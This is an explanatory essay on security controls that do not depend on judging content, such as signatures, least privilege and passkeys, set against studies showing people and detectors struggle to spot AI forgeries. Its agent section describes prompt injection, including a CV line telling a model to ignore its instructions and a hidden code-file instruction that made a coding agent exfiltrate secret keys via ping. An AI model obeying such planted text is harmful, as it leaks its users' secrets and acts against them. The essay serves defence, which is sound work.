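# Security controls that do not depend on judging content, for a world where AI output passes as genuine

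## What a safeguard can check besides the content

A content-independent safeguard is a security control whose decision does not depend on how convincing a message is. A door lock, for example, opens only with the right key, whatever the visitor says. In computing, such safeguards include digital signatures, login devices that hold a secret key, and rules that require one employee to prepare a payment and a different one to release it.

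Engineers worked out much of this idea in the 1970s to protect shared computers from hostile users at other terminals. It matters more now because AI systems produce text, voices, images and video that neither people nor detection software can reliably tell from genuine material. As fakes improve, checks that depend on spotting them get weaker, but checking a signature remains just as effective.

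Suppose two clerks, Ruth and Omar, each receive an email ordering a payment. Ruth decides whether to trust it by judging whether it sounds like the usual sender and whether its story makes sense. Omar verifies who signed the email and checks the payment against a list of what each signer may order, and he pays only if both checks pass. Ruth will make more mistakes as forged emails become more convincing, but Omar won't, because his checks don't depend on how convincing the email is.

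Omar does have to read the email to know which payment it orders. His method is independent of content only in the sense that no wording, however convincing, can expand what the signer is authorized to order.

It also has drawbacks that Ruth's does not. Somebody must draw up the list and keep it current, and Omar will turn away a genuine director who has lost her key. The computer scientist Butler Lampson observes in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) that people notice too little access at once, because it stops them working, but don't notice too much until there is an audit or an obvious attack. So in a real office, most of the pressure is to lengthen the list.

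### Three questions

Omar's method comes down to three questions. Where did this come from? By which channel did it arrive? What may the sender do?

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) provides useful terms for these checks. The source of a request is a "principal", which may be a person, a machine, a group or a role such as manager. Authentication answers "Who said this?" and authorization answers "Who is trusted to access this?". A person has no direct path to a program, so requests arrive through channels such as keystrokes, wires, network connections and encrypted messages, and the computer has to work out from the channel which principal is responsible. Some channels are poor evidence of this, such as a network address, which is "not very secure".

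Lampson and colleagues express the link between a channel and a principal with a relation, A ⇒ B, which they read as "A speaks for B". It has this consequence:

(A ⇒ B) implies that, if A says s, then B says s.

If a key speaks for Abadi, a computer may treat any message that verifies under that key as Abadi's own. If Abadi in turn speaks for a research group, the message also counts as the group's. Each link in this chain is an assumption, and if one is false, the conclusions that depend on it can't be trusted.

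A further axiom for new links is that if A says B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. So A can appoint B, but B cannot appoint itself. Frauds involving a "new" phone number or bank account depend on somebody forgetting this.

Authorization needs a rule that names a principal, an operation and an object. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) gives several sample rules, including one that would suit Omar: Jones may pay invoice 432 on account Q34. This rule does not depend on how well Jones writes.

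### Keys, signatures and tokens

Most modern systems establish who sent a message by using a pair of keys, which are two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can publish the public key. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how to use them to produce a digital signature. In most of the approved schemes, the sender's software first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it to a short digest of fixed length. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient's software, or anyone else's, can compute the digest again and use the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if anyone has altered the message since it was signed, or if the signature was made without the sender's private key.

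One practical benefit of a signature is that the message can travel by any route. Lampson and colleagues point out that when a computer fetches a signed message from an untrusted place, the signature is still equally good evidence that the signer originally sent it.

A valid signature shows where a message came from and that it is intact, but not that it is true or that the sender means well. A supplier can sign an invoice for goods it never delivered. An honest employee who has been deceived can sign a false statement, and a thief with a copy of the key can produce valid signatures. When A quotes B, A's signature proves only that A attributed the statement to B, and A "could be mistaken or lying", as Lampson and colleagues put it.

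A signature identifies the origin of a message only as reliably as the key is tied to a person. NIST gives the example of a stranger who generates a working key pair, signs a message with it and passes the signature off as the US President's. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted third party, the certification authority, signs a statement that a public key belongs to a named owner. This helps, but the safeguard then depends on enrolment, the step at which somebody first decides whose key it is.

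An eavesdropper can also record a signature and send it again. Challenge and response protects against this. The verifier sends a fresh random number (a "nonce"), the user's device signs it, and the verifier checks the answer. A recorded answer won't work later because the verifier will have sent a different number. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a nonce of at least 64 bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values. Some protocols, such as the web standard WebAuthn, also tie the answer to the genuine site. NIST counts a login as phishing-resistant only if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", which would also be a fairly good test for other safeguards that don't depend on judging content.

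Recognising a voice fails that test. The same guidelines forbid using voice comparison to authenticate someone. They also advise caution with biometrics generally, because a biometric match is probabilistic and because faces and fingerprints are not secrets.

After a user logs in, a service often issues an access token, a piece of data that a program presents with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A common type is the bearer token. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who has a bearer token can use it without proving possession of a key, so a stolen token works as well as one held by the user's own program.

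### The guard

Signatures and tokens achieve nothing unless some component insists on them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called this component the reference monitor. It checks every requested action against a policy before the action happens. The report set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time, with no way round.
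- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These three requirements are demanding. Anderson assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against them, and it failed all three. Most of the system ran with memory checks suspended, it and its supporting software totaled 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

The monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which consists of all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The size of this base depends on the security policy. Lampson gives the example of an office network whose machines may browse the web but do nothing else on the internet, with no access from outside. The trusted computing base for that policy is just the firewall. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the base includes the browser's code and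 settings as well.

Two design principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) apply to the use of such a guard. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so complete mediation depends on authentication. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job needs.

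Their airline example shows why least privilege is also a defence against persuasion. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the list of passengers on a flight. The airline may want this restriction so that police requests for the list go to the right level of management. Even if a caller convinces the agent that he is a detective, the agent cannot give him the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend denying access by default and listing what to permit. A mistake in such a list usually causes a refusal that people complain about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

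### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, such as email, a browser or a payment system. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls tools in a loop until it has finished. Along the way, the model reads a lot of text that the user did not write.

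Prompt injection attacks exploit this by using text that an agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may well comply.

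SQL injection slips commands into the data that a website passes to its database. Programmers can stop it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model receives everything as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and the material to work on. He therefore mainly emphasizes safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Lampson had already described the general problem when he listed, among the main forms of vulnerability, bad agents who give bad instructions to "good but gullible programs".

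An agent with no outside controls is in Ruth's position, because it reads the message and acts on its own interpretation. Christodorescu and colleagues think a second model guarding the first is a weak foundation for security. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still misses 1%, and an attacker can search for the inputs that get through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and puts the reference monitor outside it.

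A blanket ban on outside instructions would severely limit agents, which are useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they go, for example from a tool's manual. Christodorescu and colleagues propose separating harmful instructions from useful ones by the text's provenance and how much it changes the task. They concede that provenance is hard to assess in today's agents.

A safeguard can also enforce its rules correctly and still fail because the rules are wrong. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its rules allowed "ping", a harmless-looking network test, without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which text hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address that ping looked up.

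### A supplier changes its bank account

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a firm receives an email from a long-standing supplier giving a new bank account number. Later that day, someone who sounds exactly like the supplier's bookkeeper phones to confirm the change. An invoice for 48,000 euros is due. The firm's AI purchasing agent reads incoming mail and prepares payments.

All of this may be genuine. Suppliers do change banks, so the firm cannot refuse every such request. But a careful forgery would look and sound the same.

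A safeguard can check where an email came from. The sender's name at the top doesn't prove who sent it. Even proof that the message left the supplier's own mail system wouldn't be enough, since an intruder could have sent it from the bookkeeper's mailbox.

The phone call may not be an independent confirmation, because one forger can produce both an email and a voice. Saltzer and Schroeder favour locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single deception is enough. The email and the call do not meet that condition if they come from the same forger. Ringing back on a number given in the email is no better, because under the appointment rule of Lampson and colleagues, that number speaks for the supplier only if the email already did.

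A safeguard can also check authority, but the sample rule about Jones covers only the invoice and the account charged, not the account that receives the money. Under that rule, Jones could pay a real invoice to a thief and every check would pass. The firm needs a rule that also names the receiving account and makes changing it a separate operation, with its own short list of people who may order the change.

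The agent also needs a rule, and David C passes on a simple one from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An outsider may send the firm an invoice but may not edit its supplier records, so the agent should not be able to edit them while it is working on an outsider's email. Otherwise, the forger could get the records changed without having to convince a human.

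## Choosing which decisions should no longer depend on how a message looks or sounds

Rules like the one for the purchasing agent take time to follow, and a firm that applied them to every email would get little done. It has to choose where to use them based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether people or software can still spot a forgery reliably enough to prevent it.

### How well people spot AI output

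*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Four studies gave two results each, for a total of 34 accuracy estimates. Only 8 are clearly better than guessing (the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 50%), and one is clearly worse.

The other 25 don't prove that people were guessing. Ramos calculated each interval from the number of people who took part, and some of the studies were tiny. Two poetry critics both identified an AI-written poem, and two raters of applications to a physical therapy course picked out AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two people each, neither result counts as clearly above chance. But some larger studies do point to guessing. In one, 565 people judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans,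 and they did essentially no better than chance. Security expertise doesn't seem to help much, since 21 security professionals who judged phishing-related content in several media were right 57% of the time.

People did best with voices, where all 3 estimates are clearly above chance, compared with 3 of 7 for images and 2 of 24 for text. One of the two successes with text comes from an experiment in which people chatted with either a human or a chatbot. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and those who didn't know were right 52% of the time. That is a large difference for a simple warning, but Ramos lists only 21 participants, all of them women, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain. Warnings can also help much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which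 warning labels on AI-generated videos raised participants' accuracy at identifying them from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a web experiment in which 165 users tried to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones. They were right 54% of the time. Pavão picked the most convincing fakes by hand, so the result doesn't describe the average AI image, but it is a fair comparison for fraud because forgers also discard their bad attempts. Users who looked longer did better, but the average answer took about 7 seconds, and people scrolling through messages usually spend less time than that on an image.

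Bengio and colleagues also report two figures that need some context. People mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, and they mistook an AI for a human in 77% of five-minute text conversations.

The voice figure comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), in which 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were artificial. The typical listener said yes to only 11% of the pairs that came from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything. The clones were good at sounding like a particular person, which is what a fraudster needs.

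A separate group of 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They did better than chance, recognizing 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. At those rates, a firm that hung up on every voice its staff thought was fake would turn away a third of its genuine callers and still accept about four in ten clones.

Practice doesn't seem to help much. In an earlier experiment with older speech software, listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023, *Warning*). More recently, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reported that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make them any better at telling those voices from real ones.

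The conversation figure comes from Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Undergraduates chatted for five minutes with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o and then judged which it was. They judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time, and real humans 71% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a later experiment that was harder for the AI, because participants chatted with a human and an AI side by side and had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time when they didn't. A fraudster would presumably give it such instructions.

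All these participants could ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that people who only read the transcript of such a chat did worse than the people who had asked the questions. A clerk reading an email is closer to the position of the people who only read the transcript. Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so people would probably do worse now.

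### Training staff to spot fraud

Many organizations already train staff against phishing, in which a fraudster imitates a trusted sender to obtain a password or a click. They usually do this by sending simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomized trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organization. In 2023, the organization sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups each saw a different kind of training page when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The mandatory annual security course made no measurable difference, since employees who had just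 taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

The choice of email affected whether people clicked far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. This is a problem for any defence that relies on everyone staying alert, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success.

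Part of the explanation is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who received one but didn't finish it. Perhaps people who finish such lessons are more careful to begin with, but finishing a static page of advice brought no such benefit, which is some evidence against this. So better training might work if employers could get people to do it.

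*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an earlier 15-month trial at a large company, with even less encouraging results. Half of the participants saw a training page after falling for a simulated email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the half without training.

The emails in the San Diego trial came from a vendor's library of templates, so the trial didn't test how staff would handle messages that an AI had tailored to each of them. They seem unlikely to do better. Ho and colleagues suggest spending the money on technical measures instead, such as login devices and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

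### What detection software can do

Software is much better than people at telling real material from fake in some cases, and worse in others. In one experiment in *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 2,203 students rated 200 faces, half of them AI-generated. The students were right 49% of the time, and the better of two detectors was right 97% of the time. In another experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 short videos and were right 63% of the time. The better detector was right only 49% of the time, mainly because it labelled 86% of the genuine videos as fake.

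The fakes came from older generators, so the exact percentages are out of date. What carries over is that a detector can be excellent on one kind of material and useless on another, and its user may not know in advance which kind has arrived. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which detectors performed about 50% worse on deepfakes from real circulation than on the collections that developers normally use to test them. (Watermarks and signed recordings take a different approach, because whoever makes the content adds the evidence.)

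There is also a mathematical limit on detecting AI-generated text, which *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives. The limit depends on how differently the AI and humans write, as measured by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest possible difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that the AI produces a text in the set and the probability that a human does. It is 0 if the AI writes exactly as humans do, and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

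AUROC measures the quality of the detector. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score for being AI-written than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set. By the definition of TV, then, the share of AI texts that it flags can exceed the share of human texts that it flags by at most TV. Averaging that ceiling over all possible false alarm rates, and remembering that no detector can flag more than 100% of the AI texts, gives the limit:

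AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human texts could catch at most 12% of the AI ones.

No improvement in the detector can overcome this limit. But the limit is severe only when TV is small, which the argument doesn't prove for any particular model. Text from an AI with a recognizable style may be quite easy to detect.

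Chakraborty and colleagues replied differently in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), arguing that small differences add up over many independent samples from the same source. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of an AI's messages and 45% of a human's, and their writing is otherwise identical, so that TV is 0.1. A detector would be right 55% of the time with one message, about 84% of the time with 100 messages from the same writer, and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

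The reply is correct, and it should help a platform looking for networks of automated accounts. It doesn't do much for a firm that has received only one email asking for a change. A forger can also switch between models, so the samples no longer come from a single source.

Later results on ordinary documents have been modest. Ramos's review includes a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke in which university lecturers and AI detectors each did only slightly better than chance when judging excerpts written in the style of German theses. Bengio and colleagues conclude that detection techniques have improved but "remain inconsistent".

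Even a perfect detector of AI writing wouldn't show the firm whether the supplier's email is genuine, because the real bookkeeper may well use AI to write her emails and a thief may write his own.

### Rare forgeries and false alarms

Suppose the firm finds a detector that looks for forgery rather than AI writing. It catches 90% of forged messages and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, far better than the listeners did in the voice experiment. The firm receives 10,000 messages, including 5 forgeries.

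On average the detector catches 4.5 of the forgeries. It also flags 2% of the 9,995 genuine messages, or about 200 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms (4.5 in 204) are correct. Staff would investigate about 44 genuine messages for each forgery they found, and they might reasonably stop checking the alarms.

Even catching all 5 forgeries would raise the chance that an alarm is right to only 2.4%, because false alarms would still far outnumber correct ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 2,200 genuine messages. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for hidden instructions in what an AI agent reads, if attacks are rare.

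The detector is still useful, because a flagged message is about 44 times as likely to be a forgery as one picked at random. The firm could hold flagged messages for an hour or read them first. But it can't safely treat the lack of a flag as permission to pay, because the detector misses one forgery in ten.

### Assuming that the forgery is perfect

All of these numbers will change as AI systems improve, and a firm can't redo its procedures every time they do. It can avoid the problem by not estimating the quality of forgeries at all. It goes through its decisions as follows:

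1. List each decision that a message can set off, and write down the worst effect of getting it wrong.
2. Assume that the forgery is perfect, so that nothing in its wording, sound or appearance differs from what the real sender would have produced.
3. Ask whether the firm could still decide correctly from where the message came from, which channel it arrived by, or what its sender is allowed to do.

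The assumption is only that a forger can produce perfect content, not that they also have the sender's private key, phone or office pass. Thieves do steal such things, but theft has different remedies, and mixing the two problems would make every safeguard look hopeless.

Assuming that a forgery is perfect is a way to test a procedure, not a forecast. Real forgeries have flaws, and people catch some of them, but a procedure that withstands a perfect forgery will also withstand next year's voice generator. One that relies on staff noticing 61% of clones may not. Applying this test to everything would be a lot of work, so the firm looks at the worst effects first. If the worst effect is a misfiled newsletter, ordinary reading and a spam filter are good enough.

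Some important decisions can be made without judging a message at all. For example, a system can check a key to decide whether to let an employee log in. Other decisions depend on the content in some way, and for those it matters a great deal whether a machine can check the content by fixed rules or a person has to judge it.

### Content that a machine can check

A mathematical proof in a formal language is the clearest example of content that a machine can check. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The author's fame and writing style make no difference. A proof from an unknown AI is as trustworthy as one from a professor, provided that the checker works and the theorem is the one people wanted. Like Omar's check, proof checking examines the content but still counts as a content-independent safeguard.

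In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software under the name of proof-carrying code. It lets a computer run a program from a stranger without trusting the stranger:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only certain parts of the computer's memory.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
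3. The recipient's computer works out, from the program itself, what would have to be true for the program to obey the policy.
4. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that, and runs the program only if it does.

If somebody alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer fit and the recipient will reject the program. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy and is safe to run. The recipient therefore doesn't need a signature. Finding the proof may be difficult, but the program's author does that. Checking it is much easier, so the checker can be small, as Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be.

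The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies, so a payroll program can stay within its own part of memory and still miscalculate wages.

Test suites are a weaker but far more common form of mechanical checking. A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so confident comments in the code won't make a failing test pass. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a human or AI author who has seen the tests can write a program that handles only those cases. The author also must not be able to edit the tests.

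### Decisions that need judgement

Controls that don't judge content can't settle some questions, such as whether a piece of medical advice is right. A signature and a public register can show that the advice came from a licensed doctor, but doctors make mistakes, and no program can check the advice the way it can check a proof. Somebody competent has to judge it, and a well-written mistake may convince them.

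People can still misjudge a request, but an organization can limit the harm from a single mistake. For example, a hospital's software could refuse any dose above a fixed maximum, however good the reason in the request sounds, until a second doctor approves it.

Some decisions may also be able to depend on facts that can be checked instead of on the quality of the writing. Ramos recommends this for personal statements in course applications. In several studies, evaluators failed to recognize the AI-written documents and thought they were better. Ramos argues that statements should count only so far as they contain verifiable information about what the candidate has done, and that polished writing should not count as evidence of suitability. For example, an admissions office can check whether someone worked at a clinic for two years. If the quality of the writing used to reveal something about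 the applicant, ignoring it loses some information, but it probably reveals much less now.

### Sorting the supplier's request

The supplier's email and phone call, which look like a single request, lead to several decisions that the firm should sort separately.

| Decision | Worst effect | What can settle it if the forgery is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| File the email and draft a reply for a person to review | Someone wastes half an hour | Ordinary reading is good enough |
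| Change the supplier's bank account | The 48,000 euros and all later payments go to a thief | The channel and the authority of whoever confirms the change |
| Pay the invoice to the account already on file | The firm pays for goods that it never ordered or received | A mechanical match with the order and the delivery record, and authority to release the money |
| Accept the goods as up to standard | The firm pays in full for poor goods | The judgement of someone who has inspected them |

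Reading the email more closely can't show whether the change of bank details is genuine. Everything in it may be accurate except the account number, and a thief's account number looks like any other. European account numbers contain two check digits that let software catch most typing errors, but the thief's number will pass that check too. The firm should therefore treat the email and the phone call as reasons to start checking, not as evidence that the change is genuine.

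Ordinary code should match the invoice by comparing the order number, quantities and amounts. If the AI purchasing agent instead read the documents and judged whether they matched, text hidden in the invoice might influence the result.

Separating the payment from the bank change also makes caution less disruptive, because the firm can keep paying into the old account until somebody has confirmed the new one. If the request was fraudulent, the supplier gets its money as usual. If it was genuine and the supplier has already closed the old account, the bank will normally return the money, and the firm will have to apologize to the supplier and make a second transfer.

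## Making a login work only at the genuine site

The supplier's email would be even harder to judge if a thief had sent it from the bookkeeper's own mailbox. Someone who can log in as her can write from her address, read her old messages and reply in the same thread. Thieves commonly get this access by sending a phishing email that links to a copy of her usual login page, where she types her password. Training barely reduced clicks on such links in the San Diego trial. It would be safer if her login didn't work on a copy, whether or not she noticed the difference. Security engineers call this property origin binding.

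WebAuthn is the web's standard method for making a login work only at the genuine site. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, completed the third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August 2026. WebAuthn replaces or supplements the password with a key pair, which most sites call a passkey. The site keeps the public key, and the private key stays in an authenticator, which may be a phone, a laptop, a USB security key or a password manager. Some passkeys never leave one device, while others sync between a user's devices through a cloud account.

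### Registering a passkey

Suppose the bookkeeper reads her mail at mail.supplier.example and decides to add a passkey.

1. The site's server sends her browser a random challenge, an identifier for her account and a relying party identifier (RP ID). The relying party is the site, and the RP ID is the domain where the passkey will work.
2. The browser checks that the page is entitled to use that RP ID. A page at mail.supplier.example may use its own domain or the parent domain supplier.example. It may not use another company's domain, or a shared ending such as .com.
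3. The bookkeeper approves with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. Her authenticator creates a new key pair and stores the private key together with the RP ID.
4. The browser returns the public key, along with the challenge and the address of the page. The server checks them and saves the public key in her account.

If she uses a fingerprint, the authenticator checks it locally and the site learns only that the check succeeded.

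Some companies have a different domain for each country or brand. A W3C standard lets them publish a list of related sites that may share a passkey, but every site on the list is another place where an attacker could try to use the passkey.

### Logging in

The next login is a challenge and response with some extra information in the signed answer.

1. The server generates a new random challenge. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, which is twice NIST's minimum for a nonce.
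2. The page passes the challenge and the RP ID to the browser, which again checks that the page may use that RP ID.
3. The browser writes a short text called clientDataJSON. It contains the type of operation, the challenge and the page's origin, meaning its scheme (such as https), domain and port. The browser fills in the origin itself, so the page can't claim a different one.
4. The browser condenses this text with the hash function SHA-256 and sends the 32-byte result to the authenticator with the RP ID.
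5. The authenticator sets aside every passkey that has a different RP ID. If none remain, it returns an error without asking the user anything.
6. Otherwise the user approves, and the authenticator assembles its own authenticator data. For an ordinary login this is 37 bytes: a 32-byte hash of the RP ID, one byte of flags and a 4-byte counter. The flags record whether a user was present and whether the authenticator verified them, for example by PIN.
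7. The authenticator joins the two pieces end to end (written ‖) and signs them:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

The server then goes through a list of checks, of which these are the most important:

| What the server checks | Which component supplied it | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The operation is a login | Browser | Somebody is reusing a signature from a registration |
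| The challenge is the one it just sent | Browser | Somebody is replaying an old answer |
| The origin belongs to the site | Browser | The user was on a different site |
| The RP ID hash is the site's own | Authenticator | The passkey belongs to a different site |
| A user was present | Authenticator | Nobody approved the login |
| The signature fits the stored public key | Authenticator | The key is wrong, or somebody altered the data |

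The server also checks the authenticator's counter, if there is one. If the counter has not risen, somebody may have copied the passkey, although W3C calls this "a signal, but not proof".

### One attack, tried twice

A thief registers the domain supplier-mail.example and puts a perfect copy of the mail login page there. At first, the supplier protects its mail with a password and a six-digit code from an app on the user's phone. The attack works like this:

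1. The bookkeeper follows a link to the copy and types her password.
2. The thief's software immediately enters the password at the genuine site, which asks for a code.
3. The copy asks her for a code too. She reads it from her phone and types it in.
4. The software enters the code at the genuine site before it expires.
5. The genuine site accepts the login and sends the thief's software a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in.

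This is relay phishing. The six-digit code shows that somebody has access to her phone, but it doesn't depend on where she typed it, so it works for anyone who uses it before it expires.

Now suppose the supplier accepts only passkeys. The thief's software starts a login at the genuine site, receives a real challenge and passes it to the copy. To ask for a signature, the copy has to give the browser an RP ID, but neither the genuine site's ID nor the copy's own will work.

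If a fake page at supplier-mail.example requests a login for supplier.example, the browser compares that domain with the page's address. The address is neither supplier.example nor a subdomain of it, and the supplier hasn't listed it as a related site, so the browser refuses the request and never passes it to the authenticator.

If the copy gives its own domain, supplier-mail.example, instead, the browser allows the request. But the authenticator has no passkey for that domain, so it has nothing to sign with.

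Even if a faulty authenticator ignored the RP ID, the thief's login would fail. The browser would have written supplier-mail.example as the origin, so the genuine server would reject the answer. If the thief edited the origin, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match.

Software compares two addresses character by character, so the result is the same even if the copy completely convinces the bookkeeper. She also can't give the passkey away by mistake, because she doesn't know the private key and has no code to read out.

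### Evidence from attacks

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) studied how well Google's extra login checks stopped more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts. According to Google's summary of the results, *New research* (2019), codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%. Questions about things the user should know, such as the location of their last login, stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks, since a phishing page can ask the same questions.

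Text-message codes probably did so well, even though a thief can relay them, because many phishers in 2019 didn't bother to, though Google's summary shows a phishing page that did ask for the code. The lower figure for targeted attacks fits this explanation, since those attackers included groups who charged about $750 to break into a single account and kept trying for a month or more. So the 96% probably depends a lot on how phishers worked at the time, and it could fall as relaying gets easier.

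None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. That is encouraging, but Google's summary doesn't give the number of these users, and people who choose security keys may be more careful in other ways.

An attack in 2022 is more informative in one respect, because some of the victims fell for it. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, reported that phishing messages had deceived some of its employees. Plushcap's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), a summary of Cloudflare's report, gives the number as three. These employees entered their credentials on a page that looked identical to the company's login page, but the attackers didn't get into any Cloudflare systems because every application also required a physical security key. A very similar attack compromised the communications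 company Twilio at around the same time.

Cloudflare sells security products and credits some of them with stopping the attack, so this is not an independent test. But it shows the mechanism working after the user's judgement had failed.

The most recent evidence is a laboratory study, *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026), which examined eight ways to attack passkeys. (FIDO2 combines WebAuthn with a protocol that connects browsers to authenticators.) Berladskyy and Aßmuth carried out two of the attacks successfully, both of which required prior access to the victim's device. They conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". Their experiments show that these two attacks are possible and how much preparation they take, but not how often criminals use them.

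### How many sites offer passkeys

For *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), Bhardwaj and Sastry scanned the 100,000 most popular websites on a March 2025 list and reported that 11.3% supported passkeys. Support was more common among popular sites, at 20% of the top 100 compared with 6.9% of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. Among banking and financial sites, 312 of 847 supported passkeys.

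These figures are approximate. Bhardwaj and Sastry count 9,397 supporting sites among the roughly 78,000 their software could reach, which would be 12%, and some of their other counts disagree too. The software didn't log in to any sites, so it missed some that offer passkeys only in a user's account settings. When they tested it on 163 sites from a public list of passkey supporters, it found 143.

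A larger problem is that the census counts a site as supporting passkeys even if users can log in with one only through a service like "Sign in with Google", which about 75% of the supporting sites offer. The site has no way to detect whether the user gave Google a passkey or a password. The census also measures what sites offer, not what people use, and Bhardwaj and Sastry found that most major services offer passkeys without replacing passwords.

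### Falling back to a password

If the supplier's mail site accepts either a passkey or a password, the thief can leave the passkey button off the copy. Or he can keep the button but have it show an error message telling the bookkeeper to use her password instead. If the site also requires a code, the thief relays that as before. This is called a downgrade attack, and Berladskyy and Aßmuth rank it as easy.

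They also write that none of their attacks exploits FIDO2 remotely without first compromising the victim's system. This is true in the sense that the downgrade never touches the passkey, but the bookkeeper has still lost control of her mailbox.

Once inside, the thief can add their own passkey to the account, and it will keep working even if the user later changes her password. Signs of this attack are a new passkey that the user doesn't recognize and a password login by someone who normally uses a passkey.

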